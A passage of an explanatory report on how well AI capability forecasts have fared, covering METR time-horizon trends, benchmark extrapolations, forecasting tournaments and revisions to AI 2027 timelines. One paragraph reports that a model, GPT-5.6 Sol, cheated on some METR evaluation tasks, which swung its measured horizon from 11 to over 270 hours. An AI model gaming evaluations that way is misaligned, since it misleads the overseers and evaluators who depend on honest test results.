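This approach also requires many repeat runs. Howe used 15 runs to set the margin of error, others to test it, and further runs to count false alarms. The models were small enough to train on one consumer graphics card. A developer usually trains a frontier model once, and has no matching run in which a dangerous ability cannot form. Developers could create such runs with smaller models by removing the relevant training data, but they would then have to show that the warning works the same way in the full-size model.

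An alarm that predicts a new ability can stop working when training methods change. In a separate set of 466 runs, Howe studied grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns the general rule. One alarm that combined several signals gave a median warning of 10,400 steps with few false alarms. It stopped giving useful warnings when Howe changed the training in ways that disrupted the signals that had kept false alarms down.

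A forecaster also needs versions of the model saved at short intervals during training, which public models often lack. Pythia's developers saved versions at steps 512 and 1,000 but none in between, when induction appears. According to Aoyama and colleagues, the first saved version of OLMo had already been trained on 4 billion tokens, by which time induction had probably formed.

A developer can check its own model much more often but may still get little warning. If Howe's proportion held for a frontier model, the developer would have about nine days' warning of an ability that appeared on day 60 of training, and less than a day's warning of one that appeared on day 5.

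## Extrapolating the performance of AI agents

Outsiders cannot check a leading company's model during training the way Howe could check small models every few hundred steps. Most public forecasts of frontier models therefore extrapolate the trend in a published score. Many use METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line, to work through a task in many steps.

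There is a strong argument for such forecasts. A task may look like a hard case because every model fails it, yet lie further along a scale on which models are steadily advancing. If agents complete one-hour tasks about half the time, and this length keeps doubling at a steady rate, a forecaster can calculate when they will reach any longer one:

Time until a threshold = doubling time × log₂(threshold / current length)

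Going from one-hour tasks to 40-hour tasks takes about 5.3 doublings in task length. If each doubling takes four months, agents that can complete one-hour tasks should be able to complete 40-hour tasks in about 21 months. A forecaster can therefore use results on shorter tasks to estimate when agents will start completing 40-hour tasks, even if every model still fails them.

### How METR measures time horizons

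METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR first pays skilled people to attempt most of the tasks and takes an average of the successful times. (It uses the geometric mean, so times of one hour and four hours average to two.) Each AI agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results. In simplified form:

Chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × log₂(h / t)))

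Here t is the time the task takes a person, b sets the steepness of the curve, and h is the agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that horizons for 80% success were about five times shorter, which implies that b is about 0.6. An agent with a 50% horizon of five hours would then complete about 80% of one-hour tasks and 23% of 20-hour tasks.

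The horizon measures how hard a task is for people, not how long the agent works. It is an average over tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks of one and a half to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model may therefore gain the ability to do a particular two-hour task before or after its horizon passes two hours.

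Errors in the human completion times affect estimates of the time horizon more than estimates of its growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the forum author ErnestScribbler, allowed for failed human attempts and uncertain estimates. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor leaves their growth rate unchanged. But a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, so at the latest published pace, a forecast date could be wrong by more than four months even if the growth rate were exactly right.

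### Predictions from the trend

The 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would rise to infinity by a fixed date. In January 2026, METR (2026) revised its tasks and recalculated the doubling time. The answer depends heavily on the starting year:

| Models used for the fit | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
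|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

(METR did not retest models from before 2023, so the first row uses their old results in both columns.)

METR published its newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The doubling time is about 110 days.

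These measurements make it possible to score the forecasts that someone could have made in March 2025, when the best model in METR's paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about one hour. The obvious forecast used the seven-month doubling time. But METR had also noted that progress might have sped up in 2024 to one doubling every three to five months, although, as the post *METR Time Horizons* points out, only six data points supported this. The table extends both rates from February 2025, using four months for the faster one:

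| Date and model | No change | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 hour | 2.4 hours | 4.8 hours | 5.3 hours |
| February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 hour | 3.3 hours | 8 hours | about 12 hours |
| November 2026, GPT-6 Astra | 1 hour | 8 hours | 38 hours | about 40 hours |

Both extrapolations did far better than a forecast of no change, though the long-run, seven-month trend ended up too low by a factor of about five. By November 2026, models had passed thresholds of 2, 6, 12 and 24 hours. The forecast of no change predicted none of these four onsets, the seven-month trend predicted two, and the four-month trend predicted all of them. But the onsets all come from one curve, so they count as little more than one success. The last measurement is also less certain than the others because it comes from a news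 report, covers a new set of tasks and assumes a 40-hour working week.

A forecaster starting in January 2026 still had to choose which period's trend to extrapolate. Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a time horizon of 5.3 hours, and the three doubling times for the revised tasks give forecasts of 19, 37 and 92 hours a year later. Only the middle forecast was close, which shows why the onset test requires forecasters to choose their extrapolation in advance.

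*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a real forecast from that month. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, calculated that the long-run trend implied a time horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. She raised her median to 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40, because growth might have sped up. By early March she considered this much too low. Opus 4.6 already had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, and it had solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once. She then guessed that the horizon would be above 100 hours by the end of the year. November's figure of about 40 hours is closer, in doublings, to her first forecast than to her second.

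### From release dates to benchmark scores

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) forecasts benchmark scores instead of task lengths. It compares six methods, each starting from either a model's training compute or its release date. Two of the methods predict the benchmark score directly. The other four first predict a measure of general capability, which is either PC-1 or the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena. PC-1 is a single number that summarises a model's results on many benchmarks, and Chatbot Arena is a website where people choose the better of two models' answers.

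The route from release date through Elo has two steps:

1. Rating = a + b × release date
2. Score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(c + d × rating)))

Suppose the best rating rises by 100 points a year and each 100 points adds 1.5 to the exponent (c + d × rating). A score of 30% this year would then become 66% next year. The method assumes that the rating will keep rising at the same rate and that a given rating will still correspond to the same score.

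Pimpale and colleagues backtested the methods on 38 models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. These are the typical errors (root mean square) for the best models, in percentage points:

| Route to the benchmark score | From compute | From release date |
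|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The researchers used the route from release date through Elo for their forecasts, because nearly all leading models had public ratings.

The backtest does not compare its methods with a forecast of no change, which might have been hard to beat because some test periods lasted only two months. The choice of cases also favours methods that predict a rise. Pimpale and colleagues scored only models that no earlier model had beaten and ignored periods without one, when a forecast of no change would have predicted the best score exactly.

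For the forecasts themselves, they chose three tests of agents. SWE-Bench Verified consists of real software problems, Cybench of cybersecurity challenges, and RE-Bench of research tasks in machine learning, with a score of 1 for expert performance. They made one forecast for agents with simple scaffolding and another for the best publicly known scaffolding, except on RE-Bench. The last column gives the date for the best scaffolding where they forecast it:

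| Benchmark | January 2026, simple scaffolding | January 2026, best scaffolding | Date of a high score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | – | 1 in December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

When the forecast was made, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 62% on SWE-Bench Verified with the best public scaffolding. In November 2025, Anthropic reported about 81% for Claude Opus 4.5. The forecast of 87% was about six points too high, while a forecast of no change would have been about 19 points too low. The forecast may have been too high because its curve assumes models can eventually reach 100%, which faulty test problems would prevent.

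AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress published in April 2025, was less accurate about the same benchmark. According to the forum thread *tdko's Shortform*, it predicted a score of 85% by the end of August 2025. The best score was about 64% when the scenario came out and 75% in August. The prediction was therefore ten points too high, which made it only slightly more accurate than a forecast of no change, which would have been 11 points too low.

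The date forecasts for Cybench and RE-Bench both differ from a forecast of no change, under which models would never reach the target scores. But the RE-Bench interval covers almost eight years, so it is unlikely to turn out wrong. None of the three forecasts tests foresight on hard cases, because the method only works when models already score well enough to fit a curve.

### When the test changes

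METR's revision in January 2026 changed the horizons of models that had not changed themselves. The number of tasks rose from 170 to 228, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR also corrected or removed tasks that were confusing, wrongly scored or easy to cheat on. Some of the new estimates would have created an onset and others would have removed one:

| Model | Old horizon | New horizon | Effect |
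|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | Passes a three-hour threshold only on the new tasks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | Passes a five-hour threshold only on the new tasks |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | Passes a five-minute threshold only on the old tasks |

The revision lowered the horizon estimates for older models and raised those for newer ones, which made progress look faster. Forecasters therefore can't just shift the old trend up or down and keep its growth rate. If the revision had multiplied every horizon by the same factor, plotting the new estimates against the old on logarithmic scales would give a slope of 1. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, an audit by Fabricio Costa, gives a conversion factor of 2.3, which corresponds to a slope of 1.21, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. That slope alone would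 shorten a doubling time of 165 days to about 137, close to the 131 days that METR found, so most of the apparent acceleration between the two published figures came from the change in measurement.

Costa also compared MMLU with MMLU-Pro, using six models with scores on both. The slope was 0.98 after one common transformation of the scores but 1.31 on the raw percentages, so whether the new test is a simple shift of the old one depends on the scale the forecaster chooses. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% change in slope would require 23 to 31 models with scores on both versions of a test, while METR's comparison had seven.

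The scoring rules can matter more than the tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks in mid-2026, and METR calculated three time horizons for it. The horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these figures robust. A forecast that some model would pass 24 hours by that date would have been wrong if cheating counted as failure, but right under the other two rules.

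A test with too few difficult tasks can also hide when an ability first appears. Only five of METR's 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, and METR warned that measurements above that length were unreliable. If a model had gained the ability to do 40-hour tasks in the summer of 2026, the test could hardly have shown it. When an organisation adds longer tasks, the measured horizon may jump even though the ability appeared months before. To avoid counting this as a sudden gain, the organisation would have to test earlier models on the new tasks too.

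### How much independent evidence exists

Costa set out to forecast AI milestones but found that the public data could not support the planned analysis without strong extra assumptions. The audit covered records of 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026. Of these, 43 had an estimate of training compute and 26 had a METR horizon, but only seven had both.

All 35 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had a compute estimate, but none had a METR horizon. Of the 27 closed models, 19 had no compute estimate, including all those from 2026. Forecasters can fit a line to the seven systems that have both figures, but those systems are not a random sample. If companies disclose less about their newest models, a relationship between compute and horizon fitted to older models may not hold for the ones being forecast.

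The evidence also comes from few sources. Costa counted 71 quantitative results, of which METR's time-horizon programme supplied 52, or 73%. The results are as concentrated as if they came from fewer than two equally large sources. If METR's tasks suit a new training method, the horizons of all models trained that way will be too high, and testing more models on those tasks will not reveal the error. Costa selected the 62 systems without aiming to include every model, so these figures describe only the audit's sample.

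A forecaster without compute figures can use release dates, as Pimpale and colleagues did. But release dates are only a proxy for the causes of progress, such as more computing power and better training methods, and a change in one of those causes would not show up in the dates.

### Abilities the trend does not cover

METR's older tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November update adds tasks that require judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. The first task is a hard case for forecasting. Extending the horizon for software tasks might give a date when models will be able to do it, but nobody has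 shown that progress on one kind of task carries over to the other.

Work inside AI companies points to a similar gap. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compares horizons for 80% success. Converting a general capability index to METR's scale gives 26.7 hours for September 2026. This is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own research work, so that estimate must be about 12 minutes. The comparison is rough, because the 26.7 hours is a reconstruction, not a METR measurement, and some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. Even so, a forecaster using METR's trend to predict when agents could do such work reliably would probably have given a date much too early.

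### Did anyone foresee a change of pace?

A few people predicted that the pace of progress would change, but they were often wrong. The best of these forecasts came from Thomas Kwa, the first author of METR's 2025 paper. A comment on *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* cites his guess that the doubling time would be three to four months from then on, while ability on more realistic tasks would keep the seven-month pace. The doubling time of 3.6 months reported in November 2026 fits the first part of his guess. His forecast was more accurate than the long-run trend, but METR had already noticed the possible speed-up in its data for 2024, so he may have been extending a more recent trend.

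Others expected faster progress than occurred. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, writes that he had seen fairly compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of just over two hours. *METR Time Horizons* has so far erred in the other direction. Early in 2026 it said that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. No slowdown had appeared by November 2026, although the forecast extends through 2027.

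Pimpale and colleagues based their curves almost entirely on models that predated the new reasoning models, which use much more computing power while answering. They did not predict a change, but they warned that reasoning models might make progress faster than forecast. Their SWE-Bench forecast nevertheless turned out too high.

The speed-up since 2023 may be larger than the doubling times suggest. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that those taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. On METR's revised scale, the horizon grew from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour in about 23 months, doubling every 5.6 months. Much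 of that growth was in the easier range, but the horizon then grew even faster on longer tasks, where each doubling requires a greater improvement in the model.

A further acceleration may have begun in late 2025, and it surprised even forecasters who expected rapid progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the increase. Outsiders cannot fully check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026),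 several of whom had worked on AI 2027, called this much acceleration from AI "very unexpected" in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. If METR's estimate is right, the acceleration came about five months earlier than in the AI 2027 scenario.

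## What experts and crowds predicted

People who forecast AI by judgement can use information that a fitted curve leaves out, such as what developers are working on. Several groups have recorded such forecasts since 2021. These forecasts have been fairly accurate for scores that were already rising and less accurate for things AI had not done before, although few questions of the second kind have reached their deadlines.

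### Steinhardt's forecasts for 2022

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores that AI would reach on four tests by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The forecasters worked through Hypermind, a platform that typically pays people according to a proper scoring rule. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, compared their first predictions with the results:

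| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | somewhat higher than forecast |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (recognising pictures altered to mislead the model) | 70.4% | somewhat lower than forecast |

The results on MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecasters' credible intervals, the ranges they had thought very likely to contain the score. On MATH, the forecasters missed by 38 points, still slightly better than a forecast of no change from the best 2021 score of 6.9%, which would have missed by 43.

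This comparison depends on the closing date. The 50.3% came from Minerva, a language model whose results appeared on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts closed. Until then the best score had been about 7%. If the forecasts had closed one day earlier, the forecast of no change would have been almost exactly right, and the forecasters would have been about six points too high.

The forecasters had also predicted a score of over 50% by June 2025. If the question had been whether any model would pass 50% by then, they would have foreseen the onset but dated it three years too late.

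Hypermind's software limited how wide a range people could enter, which may have made the forecasts look more confident than the forecasters were. The limit does not explain the miss on MATH, because Eli Lifland, a forecaster who took part, said that even without it, 50.3% would very probably have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from the Samotsvety group, which has a strong track record and faced no such limit. The group put 50.3% at around its 75th percentile for 2026, four years later.

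A commenter on Steinhardt's post suggested looking at how quickly scores on earlier benchmarks had risen after those benchmarks were published. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year, almost the same jump as on MATH. One example chosen in hindsight is weak evidence, but a base rate from many benchmarks would have been a better baseline than the flat scores on MATH.

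### The 2023 round

In July 2022 Steinhardt registered forecasts for June 2023, which he made in a one-hour exercise with his research group and describes in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*. According to his *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), the new MATH score of 69.6% fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU score at the 66th, both close to the middle of what he expected. The pooled forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, did slightly better.

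Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but again predicted far too low a score on MMLU. In July 2022 their median forecast for the following year was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had worked out that combining the methods of two existing models would give 74.2%.

Steinhardt also checked whether he had been right for the right reasons. He had listed possible sources of improvement on MATH and estimated how much each would add. Most of them happened, and their effects were plausibly about as large as he expected, but he had forgotten that larger models are usually also trained on more data. Few forecasters publish their reasoning in this much detail, and without it readers can't tell whether a forecast was accurate because the reasoning was sound or because errors cancelled out.

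These forecasts were about continued growth, because a model had already passed 50% on MATH when Steinhardt made them. The rise to 70% was less than half the size of the previous year's unexpected jump.

### Olympiad gold and the 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked about a first achievement as well as rising scores. It brought together 169 people in 2022, some of them specialists in AI and other fields and some of them superforecasters, generalists with an excellent record of prediction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a review of the 38 questions (out of 172) that had reached an answer by 2025, gives the probabilities they assigned to four AI results that came about:

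| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the three questions about rising scores, the superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 12% and the experts 30%. Both groups thought it much less likely that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. No AI had won a medal when the forecasts were made, so there was no trend in medals to extend, and a forecast of no change would have given gold a probability of zero. The squared error of that forecast is 1, compared with 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts, so neither group did much better.

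The result favours the experts, who gave it almost four times the superforecasters' probability of 2.3%. But a single surprise doesn't prove that the superforecasters' estimate was unreasonable, because events with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 cases.

The experts may have done better because they knew more about AI, or because specialists tend to be optimistic about their own field. The tournament's climate questions point towards optimism:

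| Quantity in 2024 | Superforecasters | Climate experts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity | $4.50 per kg | $3.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

Here too the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, but progress was slow and the specialists were further off. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

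Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat either a forecast of no change or a simple trend extrapolation. The median of the participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change forecast, but it did not beat the extrapolation. The Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do well on both. Finley's forecasts had the same problem. To separate skill at anticipating new abilities from skill at extending trends, the Institute would have to score forecasts of first achievements separately, including achievements that forecasters expected but that did not happen.

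Some forecasters were slow to apply results from one test to another. A reader of Steinhardt's 2022 review noticed that Metaculus's expected date for Olympiad gold had barely moved after the jump on MATH. In the tournament's first stage, around July 2022, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the 2024 MATH score was 55%, only slightly above what Minerva had just achieved. They had apparently missed the Minerva result, and they raised their forecasts in the later stage.

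### The AI 2025 survey

Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, invited people to forecast AI progress in 2025. The 421 respondents were mostly junior people with some background in AI, and half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results on five benchmarks.

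Epoch AI does not include a trend extrapolation, but Pimpale and colleagues had published forecasts of three of the same scores for January 2026, which can take its place. The starting scores in the table include o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI announced in December 2024:

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Extrapolation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 0.73 | 1.13 |
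| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 66% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | – | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | – | 40.7% |

On the four tests scored in percentages, the median forecast was off by 10 points on average, while a forecast of no change would have been off by 30. The respondents did slightly worse than the extrapolation on SWE-Bench Verified and Cybench, but far better on RE-Bench.

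The RE-Bench result also includes an onset. A score of 1 matches human experts, and the best model passed it during 2025, as the median respondent had predicted. The extrapolation had put that date at December 2026. Respondents with high forecasts tended to argue that the tasks gave fast feedback and suited the new reasoning models, so they were using information that the past scores did not contain. This evidence is limited because Gemini 3 Pro's score of 1.13 covers only five of the seven tasks and the extrapolation assumed simple scaffolding. RE-Bench was also not a hard case, since the starting score was already 0.61.

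FrontierMath came closer to testing whether forecasts anticipate new abilities, because the best score was 2% before o3 raised it to about 24%. The median forecast of 40% was very close to the final score, but it combined two groups that were wrong in opposite directions. According to Epoch AI, people who answered before o3 underestimated the final score by about 30%, and those who answered afterwards overestimated it by about 10%. Epoch's own writer had also expected a score clearly above 50%.

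Respondents could also give 80% credible intervals, and about a third did. On the five benchmarks, 70% to 87% of these intervals contained the result, with an average of 81%. For the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, only 58% of the intervals did. Revenue grew about 4.8-fold in a year, and the median forecast was roughly half the true figure. Many respondents had extrapolated from earlier growth of two or three times a year.

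### Did the survey foresee new risks?

Four further questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of its own models in an area of risk. Since a rating can only move to a new level once, these were questions about onsets:

| Change in OpenAI's risk rating | Median probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, from low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, from medium to high | 30% | Yes |
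| Model autonomy, from low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Persuasion, from medium to high | 40% | OpenAI removed the category |

The Brier score on the three resolved questions is 0.26, much better than the 1.0 of a no-change forecast but no better than the 0.25 from saying 50% every time. If forecasts above 50% count as a yes, the respondents predicted two of the three onsets and missed the one about weapons. Many had correctly argued that models would struggle to invent new threats, but had not expected models to give useful help to people with only basic training, which was enough for the higher rating.

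These questions cover three onsets and no cases without one, so they can't show how often the respondents would raise false alarms. They also measure both OpenAI's decisions and its models' abilities, and some respondents thought the company would avoid reporting higher risks.

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate on the benchmarks as those who expected them later. Similarly, in the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions did not correlate significantly with beliefs about long-term risks.

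A new survey opened in January 2026. According to the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes AI scenarios and forecasts, it covers benchmark scores, revenues, public opinion and "uplift", the amount by which AI speeds up work. Its questions concern all of 2026, so the final results are not yet available.

### Achievements that came and achievements that did not

The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs a standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In August and September 2025, 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered its questions about AI in science (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). One question was whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The median expert gave this a 60% chance by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and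 colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

A single probability with such a distant deadline gives little idea of when to expect the event. If the chance were the same every year, 60% by 2040 would mean about 6% a year.

Some people had expected such achievements much sooner. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of public predictions, records that Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None of them did. The median LEAP expert gave the same probability to a similar event, but with a deadline 15 years later. Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human within a year, which the review marks as mostly false. It adds that AI's uneven abilities make the claim hard to judge, which is a good reason to set a threshold beforehand.

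*Hurtling through 2026* checks more precise thresholds. One was to solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad. Every AI system had failed the sixth problem, usually the hardest, in 2025, but several passed the threshold in July 2026 with perfect scores. Another was to produce an original text adventure game from a one-paragraph prompt, with at least ten hours of play as good as that of an acclaimed game. No model had done this when the review appeared. A forecaster who expected rapid progress everywhere would have been right about the mathematics and, at that point, wrong about the game.

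LEAP could eventually supply many more such cases. In 2026 it repeated a first-wave question about AI's effect on society by 2040, as the Institute reports in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. But the answers cannot be scored for years. Sarma and colleagues recommend frequent tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away, with a running record of each forecaster's accuracy.

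### Forecasts that were too fast

Judging by these results, experts and crowds have underestimated AI progress more often than they have overestimated it. Todd (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the 18 months up to October 2026 in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, experts did somewhat better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Developments that these leaders expected within six months tended to take 6 to 18 months.

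During a period of fast progress, however, anyone who habitually predicts fast progress will look accurate. The scenario AI 2027 is a useful check because it contains many detailed predictions, some of which were for faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimate in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable quantities advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace in 2025, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were on schedule, including AI agents that were impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice. OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than predicted.

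Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading of the scenario's SWE-Bench Verified forecast shows how much the baseline matters. The scenario was 10.5 points too high. A forecast of no change was about as wrong from the 64% baseline used in the previous section, but only 2.5 points too low from their baseline of 72%, which is close to the result announced for o3.

### How the AI Futures Project changed its dates

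The AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, also shows how forecasters respond to surprises. Its team has published its changing estimates of when AI will take over the work of developing AI. The milestones differ, so the dates below do not form a single series:

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving AI) | Daniel Kokotajlo's median is 2028, moved back from 2027 |
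| February 2026 | Full automation of coding | Kokotajlo's median is 2029, Eli Lifland's the early 2030s |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All the authors think it likely in 2027 |

An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it. A superhuman AI researcher meets a similar standard for research.

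The first revision came before AI 2027 was published. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that the team kept the scenario's date because 2027 was still Kokotajlo's single most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains that the dates moved earlier in April 2026, partly because METR's time horizons were growing faster. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That lower requirement would have brought his date closer even if progress had not sped up.

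*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, reported that the team's dates had barely changed and that better methods had made the team somewhat more confident. Less than three months later, METR published its estimate of faster progress at Anthropic, which is described in the Chinese news article *前OpenAI研究员改口* (凤凰网, 2026). A combined index of Anthropic's test results had been rising by about 15 points a year, but from October 2025 it rose by about 29 points a year, or 1.9 times as fast. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. This implies that AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), the figure that Lifland and colleagues use.

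In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's. If METR is right, that forecast had a squared error of more than 0.92. The team had expected AI to speed up research eventually, but not so soon.

Lifland and colleagues revised their dates by keeping the model and discarding the simulated futures that did not match METR's estimate. In half of the remaining futures, a superhuman AI researcher arrives by February 2027. This is a sensible way to use new evidence, but the result now depends on a small group of futures that the team had recently thought improbable. It also depends heavily on METR's estimate of the acceleration, which ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times when METR made other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions. At the low end, AI would account for a speed-up of only about 8%, and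 the team would have had little reason to revise its dates.

### Whether a revision counts as foresight

Revising a forecast after a surprise is good practice, because forecasters who ignore surprises usually do worse. But a revision isn't evidence that the forecaster foresaw the event, because the new information was available to everyone. For example, a forecaster might give an ability a 10% chance each month from January to November, then 90% in December after a warning sign becomes public. If the ability appears at the end of December, the last forecast has a squared error of 0.01, but the average over the twelve months is 0.74, which reflects how little warning the forecaster gave.

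Forecasts are also hard to judge when their dates move both later and earlier. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, readers may remember the title of AI 2027 and forget that its forecasters had since moved their dates into the 2030s and back. Scoring every dated forecast prevents forecasters from getting credit for whichever one turned out best.

Revised forecasts can still show foresight, but their record is mixed. Steinhardt's forecasts after the Minerva result were good. The survey respondents who had seen o3 expected too much progress on FrontierMath, and Cotra's revised guess for METR's time horizon also looks too high so far. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament raised their forecasts for MATH, but those forecasts were still too low.

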